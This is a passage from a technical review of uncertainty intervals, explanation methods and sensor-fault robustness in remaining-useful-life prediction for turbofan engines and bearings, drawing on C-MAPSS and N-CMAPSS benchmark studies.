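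A Gaussian process predicts by comparing new readings with the training readings, and its stated uncertainty grows as the match gets worse. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* notes that this can produce high uncertainty on unfamiliar data, as a planner would want. A deep Gaussian process stacks several Gaussian processes in layers to capture more complicated patterns. There is little evidence on engines, however. Basora and colleagues left the method out of their benchmark, and they point out that an earlier benchmark by Biggio and colleagues used only one subset of N-CMAPSS.

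### Conformal prediction with 19 engines

Conformal prediction derives the interval from errors the model made on machines outside its training data, whereas the methods above derive it from the model itself. It therefore works even with a model that outputs a single value. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the standard version, split conformal prediction. Engineers train the model on some of their run-to-failure histories and measure its errors on the rest, the calibration set. They sort those errors by size, smallest first. For a 90% interval with n engines in the calibration set, they take the error whose rank is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

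With 19 calibration engines, the rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the margin is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 31 cycles, every new prediction gets a margin of 31 cycles on each side, and a predicted remaining useful life of 60 cycles becomes an interval of 29 to 91 cycles.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that if the new engine comes from the same population, it is equally likely to be any one of the 20 engines. Its error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so the chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error is 18 in 20. This holds for any model and any pattern of errors, but a bad model gets wide intervals.

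The method needs failures, which are scarce. A 95% interval requires at least 19 engines, in which case the rank is 19 and the margin is the largest error in the set. With 18 engines the rank is still 19, but there are only 18 errors. The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. If engines fail independently, about one in twelve sets of 19 engines will give 90% intervals that cover fewer than 80% of future engines.

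The cases must be counted as engines rather than cycles, because the guarantee requires them to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Whole engines from one fleet can meet this condition, but cycles can't, because the errors on one engine tend to be similar. If an engine wears unusually fast, the model will probably predict too much life at cycle 100 and again at cycles 101 and 102. Nineteen engines with 200 cycles each provide 3,800 errors, which would be plenty even for a 99% interval if the errors were exchangeable. But the next engine will have its own run of similar errors, so these 3,800 are much less informative about how it will behave than 3,800 errors from 3,800 engines.

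Engineers also have to decide which error to use from each engine. An error measured when planners book the hangar supports a claim about that decision. For an interval that holds throughout an engine's life, engineers could use each engine's largest error, which would make the margin wider. Bui (2026) found that a similar change could make answers much less useful in fault diagnosis for a hydraulic system. Calibrating on blocks of cycles instead of single cycles gave block coverage of 0.971 and 0.946 for two models. However, one model's answers contained on average 104 of the 144 possible system states, too many to help a mechanic much, while the other's contained about 14.

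The guarantee does not hold for a new fleet. If another airline flies hotter routes, its engines' errors are no longer equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks and may cluster near the top. If 40% of them exceed 31 cycles, coverage is 60%, although the interval is still labelled 90%. Recalibrating on failures from the new fleet would fix this, but a new fleet seldom has any.

### Why coverage is not enough

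For an engine that lasts T cycles, coverage is the share of cycles at which the true RUL y lies between the lower bound l and the upper bound u:

Coverage = (number of cycles with l ≤ y ≤ u) / T.

Coverage has to be reported together with some measure of interval width, because a model can achieve perfect coverage by giving very wide intervals. A model that predicted "0 to 1,000 cycles" for every turbofan in FD001 would have a coverage of 1 without using any sensor readings.

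The plainest measure is the average of u − l. Salinas-Camus and colleagues use a weighted spread of uncertainty (WSU), which counts width more heavily as the engine ages, because by then the model has had more data and should be more certain. With w for the width of the interval at each cycle and t₀ for the starting cycle,

WSU = Σ (t − t₀) × (w_t + w_{t+1}) / 2.

An interval 50 cycles wide adds 1,000 to the total at 20 cycles after the start and 9,000 at 180 cycles. The total is hard to interpret on its own, and it is higher for engines that last longer.

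The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution. If F(x) is the predicted probability that RUL is at most x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least the true RUL and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The score is in cycles, and for a model that gives a single value it equals the absolute error. The table shows three normal distributions for an engine with 60 cycles left, all centred on 65.

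| Stated spread σ (cycles) | 95% interval | Contains 60? | CRPS (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 to 69 | No | 3.9 |
| 10 | 45 to 85 | Yes | 3.3 |
| 30 | 6 to 124 | Yes | 7.3 |

The widest forecast passes the coverage test but has by far the worst CRPS. The overconfident forecast has a CRPS almost as good as the sensible one's. A low CRPS therefore does not guarantee that a planner can trust the lower end of an interval, so coverage needs a separate check.

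### The Delft results

Salinas-Camus and colleagues measured the coverage of nominal 95% intervals in both of their FD001 comparisons. They published the weighted spread for three of the models. The table shows this spread as a rough width in cycles, assuming that an engine lasts 200 cycles and its interval has a constant width.

| Model | Coverage | Weighted spread | Rough equivalent width (cycles) | CRPS (cycles) |
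|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.33 | 680,358 | 34 | Not reported |
| AHSMM | 0.97 | 3,194,276 | 161 | 19.49 |
| Particle filter | 0.17 | 385,142 | 19 | Not reported |
| BiLSTM | 0.98 | Not reported | Not reported | 14.76 |

The LSTM's coverage was poor because its intervals were too narrow for its errors. Its RMSE was 38 cycles, but its intervals extended only about 17 cycles to either side. Normally distributed errors with that RMSE would fall inside such an interval about 35% of the time, which is close to the measured 33%. The intervals came from Monte Carlo dropout alone, so they measured only how much the network's predictions varied between runs, which was far less than its actual error.

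The width also depends on the dropout rate, which engineers choose. When the Delft group raised it from 0.21 to 0.39 for the same engines, coverage rose from 0.29 to 0.41, while RMSE stayed at about 38 cycles. The change in stated uncertainty therefore came from the setting. Salinas-Camus and colleagues call the uncertainty from dropout a design artifact. They tuned the LSTM and the particle filter for accuracy, and they say that adjusting the dropout rate or the filter's noise settings could improve coverage.

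The BiLSTM shows that neural networks can do much better. Salinas-Camus and colleagues trained it to predict a spread, using a version of the Gaussian loss, and combined that spread with the variation over 100 dropout runs. The BiLSTM also had nine sensors instead of the LSTM's one, so the comparison isn't exact. But its RMSE was only about four cycles lower, so greater accuracy can't explain the rise in coverage from 0.33 to 0.98, and the learned spread probably does. Sharma also used a learned spread and reports coverage between 93.5% and 95.2% for 95% intervals on the four C-MAPSS subsets.

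The Delft group considers the AHSMM's intervals too wide to help with decisions. The model's error justifies part of this width. With an RMSE of 34 cycles, a constant interval would have to be about 135 cycles wide to cover 95% of normally distributed errors. But error does not explain all of it, because the intervals did not narrow when the model became more accurate. With nine damage states instead of seven, its RMSE fell by a third, yet its weighted spread rose slightly.

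### A benchmark of uncertainty methods

Intervals are hard to compare across studies because the studies differ in design. Basora and colleagues removed many of these differences by applying every method to the same type of network. They used five subsets of N-CMAPSS, with 33 engines for training and validation and 21 for testing. Their calibration error compares stated probabilities with actual frequencies, so a value of 0.05 means the two typically differ by about 5 percentage points.

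| Method | RMSE (cycles) | Calibration error | Average stated spread σ (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean and spread | 8.28 | 0.049 | 8.73 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.47 | 0.071 | 11.28 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 8.16 | 0.063 | 10.68 |
| Three Bayesian networks | 8.24 to 8.62 | 0.051 to 0.089 | 8.58 to 9.47 |

The simplest method had the lowest calibration error and was the quickest to train, at 1.4 hours per run, compared with 6 to 21 hours for dropout and the Bayesian networks. Dropout and ensembles gave intervals that were generally too wide, whereas the Delft LSTM's were too narrow. The difference is probably because the dropout network here also predicted a spread of its own.

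Every method Basora and colleagues used was useful for ranking predictions, because the error fell when they kept only the predictions with the lowest stated uncertainty. An airline could reasonably act on a model's confident predictions and send the others to an engineer.

That plan fails if the model is confident about unfamiliar engines. Three of the test engines wore in ways outside the range of the training data. Errors on these engines were high, so the stated uncertainty should have been high too, but every method gave slightly lower uncertainty for them than for the other engines. In the journal version, Basora and colleagues (2025) conclude that no method was strongly robust in such cases, and that the Bayesian networks and the predicted-spread network were especially prone to overconfidence. The method with the best average calibration was therefore among the least reliable on unfamiliar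 engines.

### Conformal intervals on engines and bearings

Conformal prediction has been slower to reach this field. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier tried several versions on C-MAPSS in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*. In 2025, *Robust uncertainty quantification for online remaining useful life* presented a conformal method that engineers can add to existing RUL models. The method makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors, but that does not mean it will work on a different fleet.

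A drawback of a fixed margin is that an engine near failure gets the same interval width as one in mid-life. Conformalized quantile regression avoids this by using two models to predict the lower and upper bounds directly, then using the calibration set to determine how far to move them. In *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026), uncorrected bounds with a 90% target covered only 76.5% of cases. The correction raised coverage to 92%, but the intervals averaged 200 megapascals wide. A fixed conformal margin had nearly the same coverage at half the width, so intervals that adapt to each case are not always an improvement.

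Prediction intervals seem to suit engines better. In *Remaining Useful Life Estimation for Aircraft Engines with Risk-Aware Prediction Intervals*, Robinson (2026) applies the approach to all four C-MAPSS subsets, setting aside 30% of the training engines for calibration, and reports that it gave the narrowest average intervals in Javanmardi and Hüllermeier's comparison. Robinson's 90% intervals covered 88% to 92% of true values and averaged 42 to 59 cycles wide. With remaining useful life capped at 125 cycles, that is still 35% to 49% of the range of true values. Robinson says exchangeability holds only approximately here and advises readers to treat the coverage as a test result, not as an exact guarantee.

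His main change was to allow fewer misses below the interval and more above it, because an engine that fails before the lower bound is more dangerous than one that outlasts the upper bound. Across 707 test engines, the number below the lower bound dropped from 45 to 22, while the number above the upper bound rose from 22 to 40. The intervals became only one to four cycles wider on average. This is probably more useful to a planner than another percentage point of overall coverage.

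### Good averages can hide bad intervals

Conformal prediction is meant to achieve its target coverage on average over all cases, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. Yang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Empirical Calibration and Conditional-Reliability Diagnostics for Bearing RUL Prediction under Operating-Regime Shift*, studied ten bearings under changing load and speed. They set their intervals from the model's errors on separate calibration data. Overall coverage was on target at 0.900, but it was 0.666 when load was low and speed was high. A separate correction for each operating regime raised the lower figure to 0.941, but they devised it after seeing the results and present it only as a reason for further work.

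Robinson found a similar gap on FD002. Coverage was 0.91 overall but 0.77 for engines with 20 to 40 cycles left, which is about when a planner has to commit to a hangar slot. In the benchmark by Basora and colleagues, the predicted-spread network was very well calibrated on engines that flew short routes but far too confident on those flying long ones. Long flights made up 62% of the training data, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the reason.

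Splitting the results this way requires enough machines in each group. Even an overall figure can be uncertain. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) reports coverage of 95.24% for its 95% intervals, with a confidence range of 88.25% to 98.69%. The Delft tests had only 16 engines, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.98 is not meaningful, though the difference between 0.33 and 0.97 is far too large to be due to chance.

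Some of the unevenness also comes from the machines. *Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Remaining Useful Life Prediction Based on Conformal Prediction* found that bearings with irregular wear needed wider intervals to keep their coverage. A single margin for every bearing would be too wide for those that wear steadily and too narrow for the rest.

### Sorting uncertainty by type or by source

Even when an interval has the right width, a planner may not know how to narrow it. The traditional approach is to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, since more data can reduce only the epistemic part. Basora and colleagues recommend dropout or one of their Bayesian networks for users who need this separation, for example to choose which data to collect next.

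The formula for total variance always produces two numbers, but it is doubtful that they correspond to the two kinds of uncertainty. A network learns σ from data, so it has no good basis for σ on an engine unlike any in training. Any error in σ then comes from lack of knowledge, even though the formula counts σ² as randomness. The benchmark results are consistent with this doubt. The epistemic part should have grown on the three unfamiliar engines, but if it did, it grew too little to raise the total. The strong correlation between the two estimates in classification tasks, which Salinas-Camus and colleagues cite, also supports the doubt.

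The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on the available data, so uncertainty called irreducible is often irreducible only with the current sensors. If a model has no information about routes, the difference in wear between hot and cool routes looks random. Adding outside temperature to the inputs makes some of that variation predictable.

Salinas-Camus and colleagues prefer to sort uncertainty by source. The table adds an example and a possible remedy for each of their five sources.

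| Source | Example for an engine | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Past | Small differences in manufacture and assembly | Factory records for each engine |
| Present | Compressor wear that sensors detect only indirectly | An internal inspection, or better sensors |
| Future | Routes, weather and throttle settings still to come | A firm flight schedule |
| Model | Biases and starting parameters | More varied training histories |
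| Prediction method | The calculation that turns damage states into RUL | A comparison with another calculation |

In a network that maps readings directly to remaining useful life, the model and the prediction method become a single source of uncertainty. A larger weakness of the scheme is that there is no standard way to calculate how much each source contributes. The Delft group did not try to calculate this in its own comparison. It calls future uncertainty the most important source and the hardest to address, but gives no measurement to support this.

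An example shows why the group may well be right. Suppose an engine can take 40 more units of wear, give or take 4, and each flight adds half a unit on cool routes and one unit on hot routes. The engine has 72 to 88 flights left if it stays on cool routes, and 36 to 44 if it moves to hot ones. A model without route data has to give an interval of about 36 to 88 flights, which is 52 flights wide. Measuring the engine's present wear perfectly would only narrow the interval to 40 flights, from 40 to 80. Knowing the routes would narrow it to 16 flights for cool routes or 8 for hot ones.

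No improvement to the model can make up for not knowing which routes the engine will fly, but the airline knows the routes or can decide them. Two forecasts, one for each type of route, would help a planner more than one wide interval. The best argument for sorting uncertainty by source is that calling this uncertainty "aleatoric" would suggest that the airline could do nothing about it.

The usual test sets provide little evidence of how large this effect is in practice. FD001, where the Delft group measured its coverage, has only one operating condition. In N-CMAPSS, each engine flies routes of one length class (short, medium or long) for its whole life. A model can therefore have excellent coverage on either set without being tested on an engine whose use changes after the prediction.

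## Whether explanations show what the model used

An interval shows a planner how large the error is likely to be, but not why the model made the prediction. If a network estimates an engine's RUL at 60 cycles when its estimate for most engines is 100, an engineer will want to know which readings account for the difference. Engineers can see this directly in a readable model. For other models, they use post-hoc explanations, which separate software computes after training. These explanations can look convincing even when they don't match what the model did.

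### How SHAP divides a prediction among sensors

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each sensor a share of the difference between the model's prediction for one engine and its average prediction. It calculates these shares using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Take a model with two sensors. A network can't run with an input missing, so the software "removes" a sensor by substituting readings from other engines and averaging the results. Suppose it gets these predictions:

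| Actual readings used | Predicted RUL (cycles) |
|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 100 |
| Sensor A only | 80 |
| Sensor B only | 90 |
| Both sensors | 60 |

A sensor's effect depends on when the software adds it. If A comes first, it lowers the prediction by 20 cycles and B then lowers it by another 20. If B comes first, it lowers the prediction by 10 and A by 30. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

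- Sensor A: (−20 − 30) / 2 = −25 cycles
- Sensor B: (−10 − 20) / 2 = −15 cycles

The two values add up to −40, the gap between 100 and 60. Alone, one sensor lowers the prediction by 20 cycles and the other by 10. The remaining 10 cycles come from the combination of readings, and SHAP splits them equally between the sensors. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) lists this additive form among SHAP's limits because it can oversimplify how inputs depend on each other. The amount of computation is another limit. Fourteen sensors have 16,384 possible combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

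Correlated sensors make the values harder to interpret. Suppose sensor B always matches sensor A, the network uses only A, and A's high reading lowers the prediction from 100 to 60. If the software replaces each sensor's reading without regard to the other, A gets −40 and B gets 0, correctly showing that the network used only A. However, this method creates inputs in which A reads hot and B reads cool. No working engine produces such readings, and a network that used both sensors might respond to them erratically.

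The software can instead fill in only values that are consistent with the remaining sensor's reading. A's reading can then be inferred from B's, so B alone also gives a prediction of 60, and each sensor gets −20 even though the network does not use B.

Correlation between sensors can change the ranking as well. If a network relies equally on two matching temperature sensors, which together lower its RUL prediction by 40 cycles, each gets a value of −20. A pressure sensor with a value of −25 would then rank first, although temperature affects the prediction more.

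### How LIME fits a simpler model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the network near one engine's readings:

1. The software makes many copies of the readings with small random changes.
2. It runs the network on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies closest to the actual readings.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the sensors, to the network's outputs.

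The weights in the formula are the explanation. A weight of −3 for a temperature sensor means that one more degree would lower the predicted RUL by about three cycles. Another run with different random copies can give different weights. The weights also describe the formula, not the network, so *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) stresses the need to know how closely the formula reproduces the network's outputs for readings close to that engine's.

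SHAP and LIME can explain the same prediction differently without either being wrong. Suppose a network cuts its estimate of remaining useful life by 30 cycles once exhaust temperature passes a limit that few engines reach, and the engine in question is far beyond it. SHAP compares the engine with the average, so temperature gets a value near −30. The slightly altered copies of the engine's data that LIME uses are all beyond the limit too, so small changes in temperature don't affect the prediction and temperature gets a weight near zero.

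### Changing the readings to change the forecast

A counterfactual explanation is a small change in the readings that would have led to a different prediction. Let x be the actual readings, f the model and y the RUL that the engineer wants to compare with. The software looks for altered readings c that minimize

loss(f(c), y) + |x − c|.

The loss is small when the new prediction is close to y, and the other term keeps the altered readings close to the real ones. Suppose each extra degree lowers the prediction by two cycles and each extra unit of pressure raises it by half a cycle. The smallest change that adds ten cycles is to lower the temperature by five degrees, because pressure alone would have to rise by 20 units.

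Andringa, Baptista and Santos (2025), in *Counterfactual explanations for remaining useful life estimation within a Bayesian framework*, looked for input changes that would raise or lower the predicted remaining useful life (RUL) by ten cycles on the FD001 dataset. Their Bayesian LSTM gives a range of RULs, but the counterfactual software needs a single output, so they gave it the mean. Each counterfactual therefore moves the mean by about ten cycles, but the ranges before and after the change may still overlap heavily.

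The researchers also used the Bayesian network to search for changes to the readings that would narrow the predicted range. Adding these altered readings, or uncertainty counterfactuals, to the training data reduced RMSE from 9.56 to 8.47 cycles. Adding counterfactuals with higher and lower RULs instead raised it to 10.26. The improvement is a reason to try uncertainty counterfactuals as training data, but it is not evidence that engineers understood the network any better.

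Andringa and colleagues also propose using counterfactuals to judge repairs in advance. For example, a counterfactual might estimate how many cycles an engine would gain from being cooled by a water wash. They warn, though, that a reading may only be a symptom. If poor lubrication makes an engine hot, cooling it would raise the predicted RUL without fixing the lubrication. A counterfactual describes only how the model responds to new readings, so engineers would have to repair an engine or simulate the repair to learn its actual effect, and the study did neither.

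### Testing an explanation

Engineers can test explanations in several ways, and passing one test does not guarantee passing another.

| Property | Test | Limit of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Remove the readings that the explanation ranks highest and measure the change in predicted RUL | The altered readings may be unlike those of any real engine |
| Stability | Compare explanations for nearly identical readings | An explanation can be stable and wrong |
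| Agreement between methods | Compare the rankings from SHAP, LIME and others | Methods can differ because they measure different things |
| Agreement with failure physics | Compare the top sensors with those that the fault is known to affect | A plausible ranking may not describe the network |
| Usefulness | Measure whether technicians make better decisions | Results may differ between tasks and groups of staff |

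An early comparison on C-MAPSS found that explanation methods often give different results. Kundu and Hoque (2023), in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance is Not Enough*, trained a simple neural network and three other models, then explained the predictions with SHAP, LIME and Anchors, which produces an if-then rule for each prediction. For one prediction by the neural network on FD001, SHAP ranked sensors 9, 14 and 11 highest, while LIME ranked sensors 12, 4 and 9 highest, so only sensor 9 was on both lists.

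The two lists contain closely related measurements, although counting shared sensors makes them look mostly different. Sensor 11 measures pressure at the compressor outlet, and sensor 12 is fuel flow divided by that pressure. Sensors 9 and 14 are two versions of the engine's core speed. Either list might therefore lead a mechanic to the same part of the engine.

Kundu and Hoque then scored each method on ten randomly chosen test samples, and later scored it on ten more. The table gives both scores for the neural network on FD001.

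| Measure | SHAP | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: overlap with the model's most important sensors (higher is better) | 0.998, 0.953 | 0.912, 0.923 | 0.924, 0.913 |
| Identity: same explanation for identical cases (higher is better) | 0.798, 0.753 | 0.080, 0.612 | 0.018, 0.094 |
| Stability: change in the explanation after a small change in readings (lower is better) | 0.273, 0.351 | 0.387, 0.328 | 0.642, 0.531 |
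| Consistency: match between several explanations of one case (1 is ideal) | 0.063, 0.090 | 0.009, 0.082 | 0.000, 0.000 |

They proposed a trust score for choosing between the methods, which ranks them on each measure and combines the rankings. SHAP won most often on the first ten samples from FD001, but LIME did better on the second ten and on FD003. LIME's identity score also rose from 0.08 to 0.61 between the two sets of FD001 samples, so ten samples are probably too few to choose a method reliably. More fundamentally, the trust score only compares methods with each other, so one would rank first even if all three were poor, and all three had consistency scores close to zero.

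### Removing the readings that matter

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, tested explanations by their effect on the network's output. They ruled out running SHAP on every reading because it took too much computing, and compared three less demanding methods on 40 engines from FD001. Integrated Gradients moves the inputs in steps from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each reading. Occlusion sets one sensor's readings to zero for three cycles at a time and records the change in predicted RUL. The third method uses a transformer's attention weights, which indicate how much the network relies on each cycle.

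| Method | Change in RUL after removing the top 20% of readings (cycles) | Rank correlation after adding noise | Rank correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 35.8 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35.3 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention | 12.6 | 0.98 | Not reported |

Removing the readings that attention ranked highest had much less effect. Part of the difference may be due to the use of different networks, since the attention weights came from a transformer and the other explanations from an LSTM. The attention weights, as Nguyen and colleagues calculated them, also identify only a time and not a sensor. The team recommends against using attention weights for diagnosis.

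The test would be stronger with a random baseline, because removing any fifth of the readings is likely to change the prediction somewhat. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), a study of transport choices, included one. Removing the five features that SHAP ranked highest changed predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for five random features. Without a baseline, results can be hard to interpret. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), one model's score stayed at about 0.62 whether the software removed the top three features or the top 82. Those three may have had nearly all the influence, or the test may have stopped responding to further changes.

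The retraining result matters most for an airline that updates its model regularly. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second LSTM of the same design from a different random start, and its explanations matched the original's only moderately. Both sets of explanations could still be correct, because when several sensors carry the same information, two networks can use different ones and be about equally accurate. After an update, an engineer could therefore see the sensors ranked most important change even though the engine had not. Nguyen and colleagues recommend attaching the results of the removal test and the retraining correlation to any explanation that accompanies a work order.

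Their explanations also looked physically sensible. For the three engines closest to failure, the top sensors included pressure at the compressor outlet, as expected with compressor wear. They treat this as an illustration rather than evidence, and cite earlier research in which explanation maps could be independent of the model. By contrast, *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) presents similar maps for bearings as confirmation that its model relies on physically relevant features and is therefore more trustworthy.

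Agreement with physics is a poor test of an explanation because the model may be wrong. If a network has learned to predict failure from a sensor that has nothing to do with wear, a faithful explanation should rank that sensor first. Engineers who chose the method with the most plausible ranking would discard the explanations most likely to expose a bad model.

### Whether explanations help maintenance staff

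In *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance*, Miller, Holley and colleagues (2026) surveyed 102 people who work in aviation maintenance. About 80% considered it very or extremely important to understand how AI systems make decisions, and 37% trusted AI to help with maintenance tasks. The survey measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether explanations would improve decisions.

Many explanations are not in a form that a technician could use. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) describes a system for metro trains in Portugal. Its text explanation for machine-learning experts lists items such as "FFT of Reservoirs from Q1-size sliding window", a measure of the frequencies in one signal. Maintenance experts get a dashboard that plots the most relevant features against normal and abnormal values. The dashboard is easier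 to read, but someone still has to work out which part to open. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (2023) criticizes standard explanation methods for the same reason and proposes a method designed for bearing faults.

Clearer wording can make explanations easier to understand. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026), manufacturing workers and developers rated explanations written by a language model. Both groups gave medium to high ratings, but the workers' ratings varied more, and unexplained technical terms sometimes confused them. Participants preferred a short summary first, with details available on request.

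High ratings for explanations can be misleading. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 participants in a field other than maintenance. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, including incorrect ones, and their final decisions were no more accurate. If the same happens in maintenance, an explanation could make a technician less likely to catch a wrong prediction. Tests with maintenance staff should therefore include wrong predictions and measure how often people reject them, as well as how often they find the right part.

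### Whether the model itself must be readable

A post-hoc explanation is a second calculation, and it can be wrong even when the prediction is right. With a readable model, an engineer can follow the original calculation and doesn't need to test whether an explanation is faithful to it. This is a strong argument for readable models when someone has to audit the model line by line.

Readable parameters can mislead too. Suppose two temperature sensors, A and B, always show the same number of degrees above normal, and consider two formulas:

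- RUL = 100 − 2A − 2B
- RUL = 100 − 6A + 2B

Both formulas give 60 cycles when both sensors are 10 degrees above normal, and they agree at every other temperature. But the second formula has a positive weight on B, so an engineer who reads it correctly could still conclude, falsely, that a hotter engine lasts longer.

Real models have similar problems. Kundu and Hoque cite a test by Jakubowski and colleagues in which an explainable boosting machine gave different explanations for similar cases on C-MAPSS. This is a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. Developers sometimes don't test explanations at all. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) treats its requirement for understandable results as met because its model uses decision trees. A large tree can be hard to follow, so users should judge whether the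 results are understandable.

Engineers may also not need the network's reasons. Pashami and colleagues point out that researchers and practitioners have not agreed on which explanations are relevant to maintenance. A mechanic mainly needs to know which component is failing. A separate diagnostic model could identify it, and the mechanic could easily check the diagnosis by opening the machine. Correctly identifying the compressor as the failing part would probably help the mechanic more than a perfectly faithful ranking of 14 sensors.

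What the network bases its output on matters more to the people who build and approve it than to mechanics. A model can identify the right component by relying on a peculiarity of one airline's data, and then fail on another fleet. A faithful post-hoc explanation may reveal this before the model enters service, so it is useful for debugging even if no mechanic ever sees it.

Post-hoc explanations are good enough for finding faults in a model, or for deciding where to look first while regular inspections continue. They are a weak basis for cancelling an inspection, especially if they change when the model is retrained. Replacing a neural network with an interpretable model would remove the doubt about what the model calculated, but an airline would still have to measure how often the new model misses a failing engine.

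## Whether predictions survive bad data and unfamiliar faults

Most tests of prognostic models use working sensors and familiar faults. In service, a temperature sensor can drift by a few degrees, a data link can lose half a flight's data, or a fan can wear out in an engine whose model was trained only on engines with worn compressors. An airline needs to know how much worse the predictions become in each case, and whether the software can detect the problem.

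### Simulating a bad sensor

Real sensor failures rarely come with a record of the correct readings, so researchers usually take clean readings and corrupt them in software. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliable Virtual Sensing* for models that estimate a quantity from other measurements, such as a battery's charge from its current, voltage and temperature. They rescaled each sensor's readings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then corrupted one sensor at a time. The table gives five of the ten failures they simulated. Here x is the clean reading, s is the severity from 0 to 1, and t runs from 0 to 1 over the window of readings.

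| Failure | Corrupted reading | Effect at full severity |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | x + 3s | Every reading is three standard deviations too high |
| Linear drift | x + 3st | The error grows steadily from zero to three standard deviations |
| Noise | x + a random error with standard deviation 3s | Random errors swamp the signal |
| Scaling | x(1 + 2s) | Every reading is three times as far from the average |
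| Stuck sensor | 3s | The reading never changes |

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses "drift" to mean a constant offset, which Brandt and colleagues call a bias. A claim that a model tolerates drift therefore means little without the formula used to generate the drift. Some tests also include physical faults. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) uses recordings from a petrol engine on a test bench, with a real air leak and sensor faults simulated by multiplying the readings.

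Deliberate manipulation differs from noise because someone chooses the change to the data that does the most harm. Researchers simulate it by searching, within a size limit, for the change that most increases a model's error. A model can stay accurate despite large random errors in its data and still fail under a much smaller change chosen this way.

### What counts as passing

There is no agreed threshold that a system must meet to count as robust. Studies reviewed in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* variously used "robustness" to mean tolerance of noise, steady error levels across battery chemistries, or few false alarms. The false-alarm study tested a single turbine with one documented fault. The results were too different to combine, and the review called the evidence inconclusive.

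Brandt and colleagues use two measures that an operator could adopt. One is the average error under sensor failure divided by the error on clean data, so a ratio of 1 means no loss of accuracy. The other is the lowest severity at which any sensor failure makes the model no more accurate than always predicting the average from the training data.

All six standard models crossed that threshold for at least one failure. The two measures can also disagree, so an operator who looks only at the average error ratio can miss how easily the worst failure makes a model useless. On the battery data, XGBoost, a set of decision trees, had the lowest average ratio, 2.2, compared with 9.2 for a convolutional network. But under its worst failure, XGBoost became no better than guessing at 0.1 of full severity, while the network did so at 0.45.

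Brandt and colleagues also trained a transformer on deliberately harmful changes, a method called adversarial training. Across all nine data sets, its error ratio fell from 1.72 to 1.25, but part of that improvement came from a larger error on clean data, which lowers the ratio. On the battery data, the model became more robust by this measure, as the ratio fell from 3.76 to 2.83, but its average error under failure rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.07.

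This test used ordinary sensor failures, so it does not show how the transformer would perform on data that an attacker had altered. An attacker who understood the machine could keep false readings within normal ranges and consistent with one another. Protecting the data from tampering is a more dependable defence than relying on the model to tolerate it.

### Noise in the Delft test

Salinas-Camus and colleagues tested their three single-sensor models on noisy engine data by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every history in the FD001 experiment. The table also includes their test on an unfamiliar fault, in which they trained the models on FD001 and tested them on FD003. The BiLSTM figures come from the group's conference paper, which did not include a noise test.

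| Model | RMSE: clean | RMSE: noise | RMSE: unfamiliar fault | Coverage: clean | Coverage: noise | Coverage: unfamiliar fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 38.05 | 47.13 | 94.32 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| AHSMM | 34.48 | 37.18 | 81.88 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Particle filter | 24.05 | 67.26 | 109.52 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| BiLSTM | 33.65 | Not tested | 82.91 | 0.98 | Not tested | 0.72 |

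Noise raised the AHSMM's error by 8%, the LSTM's by 24% and the particle filter's by 180%, which took the particle filter from the most accurate model to the least accurate. Noise in a new engine's first ten readings can probably cause the filter to match that engine to the wrong training engines. The AHSMM allows for some spread of readings in each damage state, so it can treat part of the noise as normal variation.

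The particle filter's intervals gave little warning. Their weighted spread grew by 47%, far less than the error.

The test is milder than a sensor failing in service because the training and test data both contained added noise, so the models could learn what noisy readings look like. A sensor that becomes noisy after five years produces data unlike anything in training, and the AHSMM's 8% does not measure how it would respond to that. Training on clean histories and adding noise only to the test engines would have been closer to that case. Filtering the readings first might reduce the noise, but it can also remove early signs of a real fault.

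### Missing readings and faulty channels

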